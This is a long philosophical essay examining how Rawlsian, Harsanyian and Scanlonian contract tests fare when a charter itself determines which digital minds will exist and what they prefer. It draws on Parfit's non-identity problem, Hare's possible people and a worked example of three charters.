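# Choice-dependent parties in contracts that decide which digital minds will exist

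## How a contract test works when it decides who will exist

Philosophers in the social contract tradition judge a society's rules by asking whether suitably placed people would agree to them. The tradition goes back to Locke, Rousseau and Kant, and its best-known modern versions come from John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. Ordinarily, the people to ask are the society's members, because the rules are for them. It is harder to decide whom to ask when the rules also determine who the members will be.

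A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and has interests that matter morally. Whether any exist now is an open question. If people learn to make them, someone will have to decide how many to make, what they will care about, and how much of the world's resources they may use. A charter is a set of principles that settles these questions. One natural check on a charter is a contract test, under which the charter is acceptable only if the parties, meaning everyone whose agreement or rejection counts, would agree to it or could not reasonably reject it. But the choice of charter determines which digital minds will exist and what they will prefer, so the result of the test depends on the charter being tested.

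### Three contract tests

Rawls, an American political philosopher, set out his version in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined a meeting, the original position, in which free and equal persons jointly choose principles for their society. They choose behind a veil of ignorance, knowing nothing of their personal characteristics or their social and historical circumstances (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). Because each of them could turn out to be anybody, none has a motive to rig the rules for the rich or the gifted. Rawls thought that such parties would compare the worst place in each possible society and pick the society where that place is best, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. For a whole economy, this leads to the difference principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires that inequalities of income, wealth and power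 leave the least advantaged better off than they would be under any other economic system.

The economist John Harsanyi had used much the same thought experiment in the 1950s, and he thought Rawls had applied the wrong decision rule to it. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), Harsanyi objected that a follower of maximin would have to turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a tedious one in New York, because the plane to Chicago might crash. In his own model, a judge compares two societies of n people, assuming she has a 1/n chance of landing in each person's place. She chooses the society with the higher expected utility, which she calculates by multiplying the utility of each place by its probability and adding up the results.

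(1/n) × u₁ + (1/n) × u₂ + … + (1/n) × uₙ

That sum is simply the average utility of the society, so the judge prefers whichever society has the higher average.

Rawls rejected the 1/n because he saw "no objective grounds" for assuming an equal chance of being anybody (quoted on a Pomona College page about his argument). Harsanyi had two answers. The first was that a party who refuses to use probabilities and plays safe in effect treats the worst place as nearly certain, which is harder to defend than equal odds. The second was that the 1/n can be read as a moral requirement to give everyone's interests the same weight, without any lottery. The dispute continues, and in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* Weithman argues against the philosopher Lara Buchak that a version of the equal-chance assumption is untenable.

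Scanlon, a Harvard philosopher, does not use the veil, so the parties know who they are. On his view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* sets out, an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. Each party may object to a principle only on her own behalf, and objections are compared in pairs. If a principle burdens me but every alternative burdens somebody else more heavily, I cannot reasonably reject it. Many small complaints do not add up to outweigh one large one, which is the main difference from utilitarianism. Complaints also need not be about welfare. A person can reject a rule that hands out burdens by race, even if a random rule would have burdened someone just as much, because the racist rule fails to respect her status as a person.

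In one of Harsanyi's examples, a doctor has a single dose of antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. Patient A is otherwise healthy; patient B has terminal cancer, and the drug would give him a few more months. Harsanyi argued that the difference principle requires the doctor to treat B, who is worse off, whereas average utility favours A. Rawls might fairly answer that he meant his principle for the institutions of a society, not for decisions like this one. Scanlon's approach compares what each patient stands to lose. If only the size of the loss counts, A should get the drug, since A would lose most of a normal life without it. The tests differ on who should get the dose, but the same three people will have lived whatever the doctor does.

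### Choices that change who exists

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a part of *Reasons and Persons*, sorted choices by their effect on who ever lives. In a Same People Choice, as with the antibiotic, exactly the same people live under both options. Many other choices lead to different people. Parfit called these Same Number Choices if the size of the population stays the same, and Different Number Choices if it changes as well.

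His human example is a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives the child a bad start that affects him throughout his life, though it is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have given her child a better start. Most people think it would have been better to wait, and the obvious reason to give her is that having a baby now will be worse for her child.

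Suppose a girl has a son now instead of waiting years to give a child a better start. Waiting would not have been better for her son, because a child conceived later would have grown from a different egg and sperm and been somebody else. Her son would never have existed. Some philosophers hold that bringing a person into a life worth living benefits that person, and others deny it. Parfit showed that the argument holds on both views, since the girl has either benefited her son or at least not made him worse off. The non-identity problem is that a person with a life worth living seems unable to complain of the choice without which they would never have existed.

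The problem depends on a belief that most people find compelling, that what is bad must be bad for someone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* recounts, many philosophers responded by giving up this belief and comparing outcomes impersonally, by how much well-being they contain regardless of whose it is. Parfit proposed a modest principle of this sort: if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. That principle covers the girl, who has one child either way. It gives no guidance where the numbers differ, so Parfit looked for a wider principle, which he called Theory X but had not found.

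A contract test faces the same difficulty. The natural person to reject a principle that permits the girl's choice is her son, but if everyone had followed the principle he would replace it with, he would never have existed.

### Minds that makers can copy and design

Human policies mostly change who is born by accident, by shifting the dates of conceptions, whereas the maker of a digital mind would choose which mind to create, working from a specification. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the consequences, and two of its points bear directly on contract tests.

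Anyone with enough hardware can duplicate software exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of one human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. An operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a fully formed copy of the newest edition, while human parents need nine months to produce a baby. Shulman and Bostrom apply this to a universal basic income. If each digital mind has as good a claim to the income as each human, and the minds multiply quickly, an equal payment must fall until it can no longer keep a human alive. Whoever controls the copying therefore controls how many claims the income must cover.

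The other is that makers choose preferences. A designed preference is one that a creator deliberately gave a mind when making it. Shulman and Bostrom mention minds that want there to be at least fourteen stars, or want someone to press a certain red button at least once. Such wants are very easy to satisfy. Parents and schools also try to shape what children want, but they work on a nature they did not choose, and the results are unreliable.

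Even counting these minds is difficult. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) describes one model on one cluster of chips that holds conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. Shiller counts the friends, for lack of a better unit.

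How quickly a population of digital minds might grow is guesswork, though some of the guesswork is organised. In February and March 2025 Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people, among them digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They asked how long after the first digital mind it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. Welfare capacity here means the capacity to be benefited or harmed in a way that matters morally, so it is no forecast of how well the minds will fare. The median answers were:

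| Humans matched in welfare capacity | Median years after the first digital mind |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 million | 2 |
| 1 billion | 5 |
| 1 trillion | 10 |

These figures depend on the assumption that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, but the same respondents' median probability for a digital mind of any kind by that year was only 40%. As one respondent observed, the assumption also biases the answers towards speed, because if somebody builds a digital mind that soon, digital minds are presumably easy to build. The estimates varied widely, and the mean for a trillion humans was nearly 500 years even without the people who answered "never". The survey also measures considered opinion on a subject with no track record, and Caviola and Saad themselves warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important are probably overrepresented in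 the sample.

Shiller instead projected the demand for AI products and the supply of chips. He estimated that there would be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and perhaps billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. He counts systems with outward traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, whether or not they experience anything, so his figures neither confirm nor contradict the survey. It matters little for contract tests which estimate is closer to the truth, as long as the number could be very large and people would be choosing it.

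### A reserve for humans

If digital minds could soon outnumber humans and live well on fewer resources, what would be left for humans? Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies for dividing resources between humans and what they call super-beneficiaries, beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Policy A gives all resources to humans, Policy B gives all of them to super-beneficiaries, and Policy C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

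They argue that Policy C does very well by both standards, even though it looks lopsided. A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, should think C about 99.99% as good as B, because it diverts only one part in ten thousand from the most efficient use. From an ordinary human point of view, they suggest, C may be more than 90% as desirable as A, because an economy of digital minds could be so much richer than today's that a ten-thousandth of it would still be a fortune. The 99.99% is close to arithmetic, but the 90% is a judgement that assumes more resources add little to a human life beyond some level of wealth.

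A human reserve is the share that a charter sets aside for biological humans, and policy C contains a very small one. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a later list of tentative proposals, repeats the three policies and then offers three minimum levels for humanity's share. The first is that everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life. The second is that everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. The third is that incumbent humanity should control a significant fraction of all resources and wealth, "e.g. 10%". Bostrom and Shulman call the case for each level plausible, but weaker than the case for the level before it.

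For a world of some eight billion people, a quadrillionth each is about 0.0008% of the total, which is less than the reserve in policy C. The 10% is a thousand times that reserve. Unlike the smaller amounts, it is not negligible to a total utilitarian, because it would give up roughly a tenth of the best achievable outcome. Bostrom and Shulman say they are not ready to endorse their proposals with confidence, and of the three minimums, they claim the weakest case for the 10%.

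A reserve of any size is open to a kind of objection Scanlon allows, which concerns the reason for the division rather than the amount. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. They partly answer that very different minds may be owed different things, but concede that this does not help with digital minds that closely resemble human ones. They also raise the possibility of engineering new minds to support the humans' privileges. Such minds would consent to the reserve because they were designed to.

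### Two circularities

Now put a charter with a human reserve to a contract test. Something goes wrong in two places.

The charter determines who the parties are. Rawls's parties attend to the worst-off member of society, but who belongs to that society depends on the charter they pick. Harsanyi's judge needs to know how many minds will exist before she can work out any probabilities, and that number is one of the things she is choosing. Scanlon's test requires knowing whose objections to consider. If the parties include only minds that will exist, they can't be identified until the charter is settled, but if they include every mind that might exist, most of them will never exist. Parfit's objection to parties who know they will exist arises from this difficulty.

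The charter also determines what the parties want. Harsanyi insisted that a judge who imagines herself in another person's place must take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. To decide whether a diet heavy in fish is fair to the students in a dormitory, she should ask whether they like fish, not whether she does. This is sensible for students, but if the caterer could settle their tastes in advance, he could get her approval for almost any menu by making the students like it. Harsanyi's way of comparing one person's utility with another's also relied on the postulate that the same basic psychological laws govern all human preferences, and there is no guarantee that those laws would govern the preferences of minds built to order.

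Either problem can occur without the other. A charter could set the number of new minds and leave their preferences to chance. Or it could permit someone to rewrite the goals of existing digital minds, which Bostrom and Shulman expect to become possible. This would change what the parties want without changing the population. A charter is self-endorsing if the parties who exist under it, including the minds it creates, accept it. One can therefore produce such a charter either by choosing which minds to create or by choosing what the parties will want.

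### Charters R, O and N

An invented example illustrates the tests. Its figures represent lifetime welfare, on a scale where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. They are not predictions.

| Charter | Humans | Digital minds | Lives in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (reserve) | 10 at 50 | 100 at 40 | 110 |
| O (open) | the same 10 at 5 | 1,000 others at 30 | 1,010 |
| N (none created) | the same 10 at 45 | none | 10 |

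The humans do better under charter R than under N because they keep a protected share and the work of the digital minds makes them a little richer than they would be alone. Under charter O, the humans have no protected share. The makers create ten times as many minds, of a different kind, and competition for resources leaves the humans with lives that are barely good.

The ten humans are necessary people, since they exist whichever charter is chosen. The 1,100 digital minds are contingent people, because their existence depends on the choice. Together they make up 1,110 possible people, though they do not all exist under any one charter. Any two of the three charters lead to populations of different sizes, so choosing between them is a Different Number Choice, and Parfit's principle for equal populations does not apply. Only the humans can compare their lives across all three charters. The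 hundred minds of R and the thousand of O have no member in common, so each digital mind exists under one charter and would never have existed under the others.

The example makes two assumptions that are far from obvious: that each copy counts as one individual, and that a unit of welfare is the same for a human as for a digital mind. Parfit would allow only rough comparisons of welfare even between two people. The example also doesn't specify what the digital minds want. The hundred minds of charter R might welcome the human reserve or resent it, depending on how their makers built them.

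## Parfit's objection to parties who know they will exist

Rawls applied his contract to the question of how much each generation should save for the next, a choice that affects who will later exist. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) warned that justice between generations "subjects any ethical theory to severe if not impossible tests". He counted as saving not only the factories and machines a generation leaves behind, but also its knowledge, skills and working institutions.

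Rawls wanted a separate just savings principle because neither the difference principle nor maximising total utility sets a sensible rate of saving. The difference principle gives priority to the worst-off, who are likely to be the earliest generations, and nothing that later people do can help them. Rawls concluded that it would require too little saving or none. Maximising total utility may require too much. If capital is productive and the population can grow, the benefits to later people may be so large that poor generations have to make heavy sacrifices for rich ones. The just savings principle instead sets a rate for each stage of a society's development. The rate is low while people are poor, rises as they grow richer, and falls to zero once just institutions are secure.

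### Parties who are all alive at once

Rawls adopted what he called the present time of entry interpretation of the original position, on which the parties who agree on the schedule all belong to the same generation and know that they do. The veil hides only which generation it is and how wealthy it is. Each party tries to secure as many primary goods as possible, meaning things such as income and liberty that are useful whatever a person wants from life.

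Parties like these have no reason to save. Earlier generations have either saved or not, which no agreement made now can change, and whatever the parties save will go to someone else. In the talk *The good news about just saving*, Mogensen calls this the deepest obstacle to Rawls's account of saving. In the Oxford thesis *What We Owe to Future People*, Finneron-Burns (2015) points out that the argument also requires the parties to know that theirs is the first generation the principle will bind, an assumption Rawls implies but doesn't state. Otherwise a rule of saving nothing might hurt them, because their own predecessors would have followed it.

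Rawls's first solution was to change what the parties want by making them heads of families who care about the next generation or two. Their children will care about the generations after that, and so on indefinitely, so the concerns of successive generations overlap.

Finneron-Burns finds this ad hoc. Rawls's parties care about their grandchildren but not about one another, and he does not explain the difference. Someone who wanted more equality among contemporaries could just as well stipulate that the parties care about their neighbours. The chain also fails to prevent slow harms, which the political philosopher Brian Barry called "sleepers". A generation might use up a resource so gradually that its grandchildren have plenty but people five generations later have none. The solution would suit a charter for digital minds even less well, because concern for family lines would protect such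 minds only if humans thought of them as descendants.

The present time of entry reading has one advantage. The parties cannot choose themselves out of existence, because they are already alive and their principle takes effect from their own time onwards. They can still affect the existence of others. Cormack (2019) observes in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice* that people alive now can influence both how many people come later and who they are.

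### Choosing what earlier generations should have done

The revised edition keeps the family lines and adds a second requirement, that the parties choose a principle they would wish all earlier generations to have followed. Finneron-Burns finds that the argument in Rawls's later books, *Political Liberalism* and *Justice as Fairness*, relies on this requirement, which lets the parties be self-interested again.

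If a party proposes that nobody should save, her generation keeps everything it produces but inherits nothing. If she proposes that everybody should save nearly everything, her generation inherits a great deal but has to pass almost all of it on. She does best by proposing a savings rate in between, and she reaches that result without caring about later generations.

The drawback is that the principle now applies to times before the parties' own. Finneron-Burns imagines an original position with people from two generations, A and B, who agree on a very high rate of saving. To comply, Generation A travels less, invests in green technology and gives up meat. These changes affect who meets whom. A man who takes a job at a wind energy plant may meet his wife there. Without the investment, he would have worked in a coal mine, perhaps met a different woman, and had different children. The high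 rate therefore produces a different Generation B than a low rate would have.

Yet members of Generation B were at the meeting. They assumed they would exist whichever rate they chose, but their existence depended on that choice. Finneron-Burns cites the philosopher Cécile Fabre, who objects that people in this position could agree to a rule that prevents their own births. Limiting the meeting to a single generation doesn't help, since that generation is still choosing what its parents and grandparents should have done.

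Finneron-Burns considers one way to avoid the objection. The parties choose the principle they would have wanted their predecessors to follow, but their predecessors may have followed a different one. If so, the choice does not change the past or threaten the parties' existence. She replies that this brings back the assumption that the principle binds only from the parties' own time onwards, which the rule about predecessors was supposed to make unnecessary.

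The incoherence may not matter much when the parties are choosing a rate of saving. Suppose that every rate leads to the same number of people. A party who assumes that she will be somebody in Generation B will ask what life is like there under each rate, and will favour a rate that makes it go well. That is a sensible way to choose, even though that somebody would be a different person under each rate. It also gives the answer most people want about the 14-year-old girl, since a party who assumes that she will be the girl's child, whichever child that is, would prefer the better start. Assuming that one will exist causes more problems when the choice also determines how many people there will be.

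### Certainty as a bias

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) raised his objection while looking for a way to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, which he found very hard to accept. This is the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger possible population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives would be barely worth living. The conclusion follows if the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of whatever makes life worth living.

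Some philosophers had claimed that a contract could explain what is wrong with preferring a larger population of worse-off people to a smaller population of better-off people. They argued that a self-interested party behind the veil would choose the smaller population, because she would then be certain to be better off.

Parfit agreed that she would, but denied that her choice was impartial. The veil makes a choice impartial only if the parties don't know whether the principle they choose would disadvantage them. If a principle would disadvantage women, the parties must not know their sex. A principle about population affects how many people exist, so he argued that parties who assume they will exist whatever they choose are like parties who assume they are men when choosing a principle that disadvantages women. He attributed the objection to earlier writers, including Barry.

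Rawls's parties make this assumption. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper quotes Rawls's remark that they "know that they already hold a place in some particular society".

The comparison with sex is weak in one respect. Women suffer from a principle that disadvantages them, but it is hard to find anyone who suffers in the same way from a principle that keeps the population small. Parfit argued that being caused to exist can benefit a person, but he did not think that never existing would have been worse for them. On his view, then, such a principle does not harm the people who never exist because of it.

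That weakens the charge of bias but does not eliminate it. A party who is certain to exist treats the lower quality of life in a large population as a loss to herself. She gives no weight to the extra people getting lives worth living, because she expects to have a life in any case. If those lives are good for the people who have them, she is ignoring a benefit, although a veil of ignorance is supposed to make her take everyone's benefits seriously. People who deny that existence can benefit a person will be less troubled by this omission.

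### The Two Hells

Parfit expected that a defender of the contract might reject his charge of partiality and continue to assume that the parties will exist. His next example, meant for that defender, concerns the last generation in human history, just before the sun explodes, and has two possible outcomes.

| | People in the last generation | What each of them suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Hell One | 10 | great agony for 50 years |
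| Hell Two | 10 million | equally great agony for 50 years minus a day |

Everyone in the two Hells is innocent, and their lives are much worse than nothing. A self-interested party who knows that she will be in one of the Hells should prefer Hell Two, because she would suffer for one day less, a reduction of less than 0.01%. But Hell One contains a total of 500 years of agony across all its people, and Hell Two contains almost 500 million. Parfit says that Satan would not be acting less badly if he brought about Hell Two.

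The result doesn't depend on how cautious the party is. Everybody within each Hell suffers equally, so the worst position is the same as the average one, and Rawls's maximin and Harsanyi's equal chances both select Hell Two. Under either rule, the party is certain to have exactly one life and compares only how bad that life would be, so it makes no difference to her whether nine or 9,999,999 others share her fate.

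This example avoids the weak point in the comparison with sex, because Parfit no longer needs to claim that people who never exist lose anything. The extra people in Hell Two exist and suffer terribly. He concluded that a method of moral reasoning that completely ignores their suffering cannot be acceptable.

This does not immediately show that parties who are certain to exist also reach the wrong conclusions about good lives. Many people think it would be wrong to create a miserable child but see no moral reason to create a happy one, a pair of views that Parfit calls the Asymmetry. People who hold both views could keep Rawls's parties for choices between good lives and add a separate rule against creating bad ones. That rule would have to come from outside the contract, because the parties as described would never propose it.

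Rawls could also reply that he offered his contract as a way to choose just institutions, not to rank hells. This reply has some force against Parfit's example, but less when the parties are choosing a charter, because a charter is an institution and may well determine whether someone can make ten copies of a suffering mind or ten million. A test that favored making ten million because each would suffer one day less would leave out the most important consideration, which is how many minds suffer.

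### Replies to the objection

It is hard to see what the parties should believe instead. Finneron-Burns reports Fabre's remark that parties in the original position can be sure only of their own existence. Fabre also complains that such parties may choose a principle under which they never exist. A person who is deliberating can hardly doubt that she exists, but if she takes her existence as settled, she assumes something that the decision was supposed to settle. Parfit considered parties who do not know whether they will ever exist, and thought we could not imagine their situation.

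Barry's response, again as Finneron-Burns reports it, is more sympathetic to the contract. He was inclined to agree that only actual people (those who have existed, do exist or will exist) count, and that leaving out people who are never born does them no wrong. But he thought this should be the conclusion of an argument, not one of its premises. A contract theorist who admits only parties certain to exist has already decided that no one else has a say, so the contract cannot independently support the claim that a charter does no wrong to the minds it fails to create.

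David Heyd, whom Finneron-Burns also discusses, held that the veil can hide a party's sex, wealth and talents but not her existence, which may be the only particular fact about herself that she has to know. He agreed with Parfit that giving her this knowledge begs the question, but he drew the more drastic conclusion that the parties cannot decide on principles that affect who will exist. This limits contracts to governing relations between people, and excludes their creation.

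Parfit noted that Rawls did not think the contract could plausibly cover the treatment of animals. He argued that, for a different reason, it could not plausibly cover decisions about how many people will exist either.

Heyd's restriction avoids the incoherence, but it excludes many choices from the contract. Although a savings principle isn't about creating anybody, it could change who is born, as the wind plant and the coal mine show. So could an energy policy, or almost any other policy with effects over several generations. If the contract cannot cover any choice that affects identities, Rawls cannot use it for justice between generations. A narrower restriction, which Parfit's objection suggests, would exclude only choices that affect how many people there are.

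Applied to a charter, the narrower restriction would place rules about which digital minds to create, and how many, outside the contract, and keep rules for dividing resources among existing minds and humans within it. But the two kinds of rules affect each other. A large human reserve leaves less hardware on which to run digital minds. If every mind has a right to a generous share, makers may create fewer of them. And if the division rules are agreed after the minds are created, whoever creates the minds also selects the parties who will agree on those rules. There would be a hundred digital minds at the meeting with charter R's population and a thousand with charter O's.

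### Why both rules choose charter N

Suppose instead that the contract does apply to the three charters, and that a party behind the veil knows she will exist whichever she chooses. She doesn't know whether she will be one of the ten humans or one of the digital minds. With Harsanyi's equal chances she picks the charter with the highest average welfare, and with maximin the one whose worst-off position is best. (Rawls did not propose using maximin to settle the size of a population, and he set the difference principle aside even for saving, so this is an extension of his rule.)

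| Charter | Lives in all | Average welfare | Worst-off position |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (reserve) | 110 | 40.9 | 40 |
| O (open) | 1,010 | 29.8 | 5 |
| N (none created) | 10 | 45 | 45 |

For example, the average for R is (10 × 50 + 100 × 40) / 110, or about 40.9. Both rules rank N first, R second and O last.

Maximin and the equal-chance party both rank R, the charter with the human reserve, above O, the open charter, but for different reasons. Maximin ranks O last because ten humans live at 5 under it. The equal-chance party gives those humans little weight because they fill only ten of the 1,010 places. If they lived at 50, O's average would rise only from 29.8 to 30.2. She prefers R mainly because its digital minds live at 40, while those under O live at 30. When digital minds greatly outnumber humans, ranking charters by their average gives a human reserve very little protection.

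The choice of N over R is stranger. The ten humans exist under both charters, and each is worse off under N, at 45 instead of 50. Nobody else exists under N, so the party has chosen a charter that is worse than R for everyone who lives under it. Under R, a hundred digital minds would also have existed and had good lives.

Her calculation shows how this happened. Under R she has a 1 in 11 chance of being a human, with a welfare of 50, and a 10 in 11 chance of being a digital mind, with a welfare of 40. Under N she is certain to be a human at 45. Moving from R to N therefore costs her 5 if she would have been a human, and appears to gain her 5 if she would have been a digital mind:

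(1/11) × (−5) + (10/11) × (+5) ≈ +4.1

Each of the ten humans would really suffer the loss, but nobody would receive the gain, because choosing N doesn't turn any digital mind into a human. The digital minds in R just never exist. But the party is sure that she will be someone, so when the hundred places disappear, she moves the probability she had assigned to them to the ten remaining human places, and her calculation counts the absence of a life as a better life.

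The same thing happens under maximin, without probabilities. The lowest position is 40 under R and 45 under N. The worst-off position seems to improve only because the charter has removed the people who would have been at 40, without moving anyone up from 40 to 45.

This is why a party who is certain to exist sees no loss in failing to create a good life. She always expects to have some other life instead. But she does count creating a life below the average as a risk, because she might be the one who has to live it. Even someone who thinks there is no moral reason to create happy minds should find her verdict odd. That belief might justify ignoring the hundred minds, but it gives no reason to make the ten humans worse off to avoid creating them.

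New minds would also have to meet a high standard. If the humans under R stay at 50, the hundred digital minds would need a welfare of 44.5 for the equal-chance party to be indifferent between R and N, and 45 under maximin. R would fail both tests if the minds were at 44, almost as well off as the humans under N. Adding more minds can also make the equal-chance party reject R. Suppose the humans could stay at 50 with fewer digital minds, each at 40. The party would prefer R to N with nine minds, be indifferent with ten, and prefer N with eleven, even though the eleventh mind would have as good a life as the first and would leave everyone else as well off as before.

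## A veil of ignorance over existence itself

The party who chose charter N made a mistake because she was sure she would exist. The obvious remedy is to make the parties all the possible people, none of whom knows whether she will ever exist. The example has 1,110 possible people, and whichever charter they pick, at least a hundred of them will never exist.

Rawls would not have agreed to this. He thought that even a meeting of people from different generations would "stretch fantasy too far". Finneron-Burns wonders why such a meeting should be harder to imagine than parties who do not know their own age or sex. *A Value or an Obligation?*, a chapter on Rawls and future generations, argues that Rawls never directly addressed the identity of possible people, and so could not fully settle the terms on which future people enter the original position.

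### Hare's lives and nonlives

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare went further. In a 1973 review of *A Theory of Justice*, he complained that Rawls's parties chose rules only for themselves and perhaps their successors, when they should have chosen for people at every time. Partridge quotes the review at length in *Rawls and Posterity*. Finneron-Burns reports that Hare preferred a meeting of possible people, which removes the one exception to the veil and gives everyone who might exist a place.

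In *Abortion and the Golden Rule* (1975), Hare also gave an argument for counting possible people that doesn't rely on a meeting. Under the Golden Rule, we should do to others as we wish them to do to us. Hare extended this to say that we should also do to others what we are glad others did to us. Most people are glad that nobody aborted them, so, other things being equal, they should not abort a fetus that would grow into somebody equally glad to be alive. They are also glad that their parents conceived them, so the same reasoning gives them some duty to have children.

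A strange origin makes no difference to this argument. The philosopher Michael Tooley imagined a drug that turns a kitten embryo into a being with a human mind, and thought nobody would have a duty to spare an embryo that had received it. Hare replied that if he discovered he had started life as such an embryo, he would be just as glad that nobody had aborted it. By the same reasoning, a mind that began as a program would count, as long as it was glad to exist.

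Duties to possible people conflict, because having one child often means not having another. Hare proposed settling the conflict by asking what we would want if we had to take the place of everyone affected, one after another in random order. Suppose a pregnant woman has had rubella and her child would be so disabled that its life would be miserable, but if she ends the pregnancy she will later have a healthy child instead. Someone who takes both children's places gets one life and one non-existence either way. The life is miserable if she continues the pregnancy and happy if she ends it, so ending it is plainly better. More often, the second child is only a possibility. Hare put a normal fetus's chance of becoming a living child at about 80% and thought the chance of a replacement was much lower, so in ordinary cases his test favours continuing the pregnancy.

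For population policy as a whole, the places include every life and every "nonlife". Hare concluded that anyone who had to go through all of them would choose the greatest total utility, as the classical utility principle recommends. He denied that this would mean unlimited procreation. Even if people could produce fully grown adults by waving a wand, he argued, at some point one more adult would burden the others by more than she gained. The maker of a digital mind could do something close to this by copying it.

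### From equal chances to total welfare

*Rawls on average and total utility* (Kavka 1975) and a comment with the same title (Barry 1977) are about how Rawls's contract bears on average and total utility. If the parties to the contract are possible people, a short calculation leads to total utility.

Start with a fixed list of everyone who would exist under at least one option, and let M be its length. A party has an equal chance, 1/M, of being any person on the list. Under a given charter, n of them exist, with welfare u₁ to uₙ, and the other M − n never do. If never existing has a value of 0, the party's expected welfare is:

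(1/M) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) + (1/M) × (M − n) × 0 = total welfare / M

The list includes everyone who could exist, so M is the same for every charter. Dividing every total by the same number doesn't change their order, so the charter with the highest total also gives a party the highest expected welfare. Harsanyi's judge ends up with the average because she divides by n, which changes with the charter.

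Assigning never existing a value of 0 assumes that it is exactly as good as a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. Many philosophers deny that the two can be compared at all. According to *Critical-level utilitarianism and the population-ethics dilemma*, an assumption of this kind is the main problem with Sumner's 1978 attempt to extend Rawls's veil to possible people.

Granting the 0, the three charters come out as follows:

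| Charter | A party's chance of existing | Total welfare | Expected welfare (total / 1,110) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (reserve) | 9.9% | 4,500 | 4.05 |
| O (open) | 91.0% | 30,050 | 27.07 |
| N (none created) | 0.9% | 450 | 0.41 |

This party no longer prefers N to R or rejects a good life because it would lower the average. She also gets Parfit's Two Hells right. If none of the ten people in Hell One are among the ten million in Hell Two, she has about a one-in-a-million chance of suffering in Hell One and is almost certain to suffer in Hell Two, so she picks Hell One.

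But she chooses charter O, and by a wide margin. Each human has 45 less under O than under R, a combined loss of 450. Fifteen extra digital minds at 30 each would make up for that, and O has nine hundred extra. A party who reasons this way will accept a human reserve only when the humans gain more from it than is lost by having fewer or worse-off digital minds. If digital minds need few resources to run, that will rarely be true of a large reserve.

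### Whether anyone can suppose that she never exists

Parfit thought the question put to these parties made no sense. Choosing rationally under uncertainty means asking what would be best if each possibility turned out to be the actual one, and Parfit held that we cannot ask this about our own nonexistence. A woman behind the veil can suppose that, for all she knows, she is a man. She can also imagine a different history in which her parents never met and she was never born. But she cannot suppose that she never exists in the actual history of the world, since she is there doing the supposing.

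Some philosophers find merely possible people easier to think about. Melinda Roberts, whom Finneron-Burns mentions, asks whether the loss such a person incurs by being left out of existence counts against the choice to leave them out. She is describing what one choice would have given someone who exists only if we make it, and presumably doesn't believe that this person is waiting somewhere. That seems intelligible, but it doesn't answer Parfit, whose objection was about the person deliberating. We may be able to say what a charter would do for a mind that never exists without being able to deliberate as that mind. Finneron-Burns grants the idea for the sake of argument but doesn't think it coherent either.

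Hare's version handles this better. His reasoner knows that she exists and considers each place in turn, so she never has to believe that she might not exist. She only has to assign a value to a nonlife and add it to the rest.

However, the contract then consists only of adding up interests. Like Harsanyi's 1/n, the 1/M can represent a moral requirement instead of a lottery, but the requirement is to give the interests of people who may never exist the same weight as everyone else's. That assumes these people have a claim on us, which is one of the things the parties were supposed to decide.

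Hare did try to show independently that they have one. He answered the objection that nobody can identify a possible person by pointing out that he could refer to the next man to occupy his desk at the library without knowing who it would be. "The person who will be born if this couple conceives in exactly five minutes" picks somebody out in the same way. He answered the objection that possible people are not actual by comparing two cases. In the first, we behave badly and halve the size of the next generation. In the second, we behave much worse, say by releasing enough radioactive material to sterilise everybody, and there is no next generation. Hare found it odd to say that we had done badly by the next generation in the first case but not in the second.

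An opponent can reject the comparison by saying that in the first case we have treated badly only the people who were born, if we left them worse off, and that in the second case there are no such people. Sterilising everybody would still be terrible, especially for the people sterilised. Hare's reply about identification is stronger, and it works even better for digital minds than for children, because a maker can write out a complete specification before running anything. However, a specification identifies a design, and one design can run many times.

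### Serving parties who never exist

Barry doubted that it makes sense to choose principles to advance the interests of people most of whom will never exist. Possible combinations of egg and sperm vastly outnumber the people who will ever live, so nearly everyone at a meeting about human population would be someone who never exists. In the example, the proportion of parties who never exist depends on the choice. It is 1,100 of the 1,110 under N, but only 100 under O.

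Finneron-Burns replies that each party knows she may exist, and so has reason to choose principles she would be prepared to live by. If parties who did not know their sex chose a principle that benefits women, and all of them turned out to be men, nobody would think the choice had been unfair, just as a fair lottery remains fair whatever its outcome. This reply seems right about the procedure, but it does not make the result easier to live with for those who do exist.

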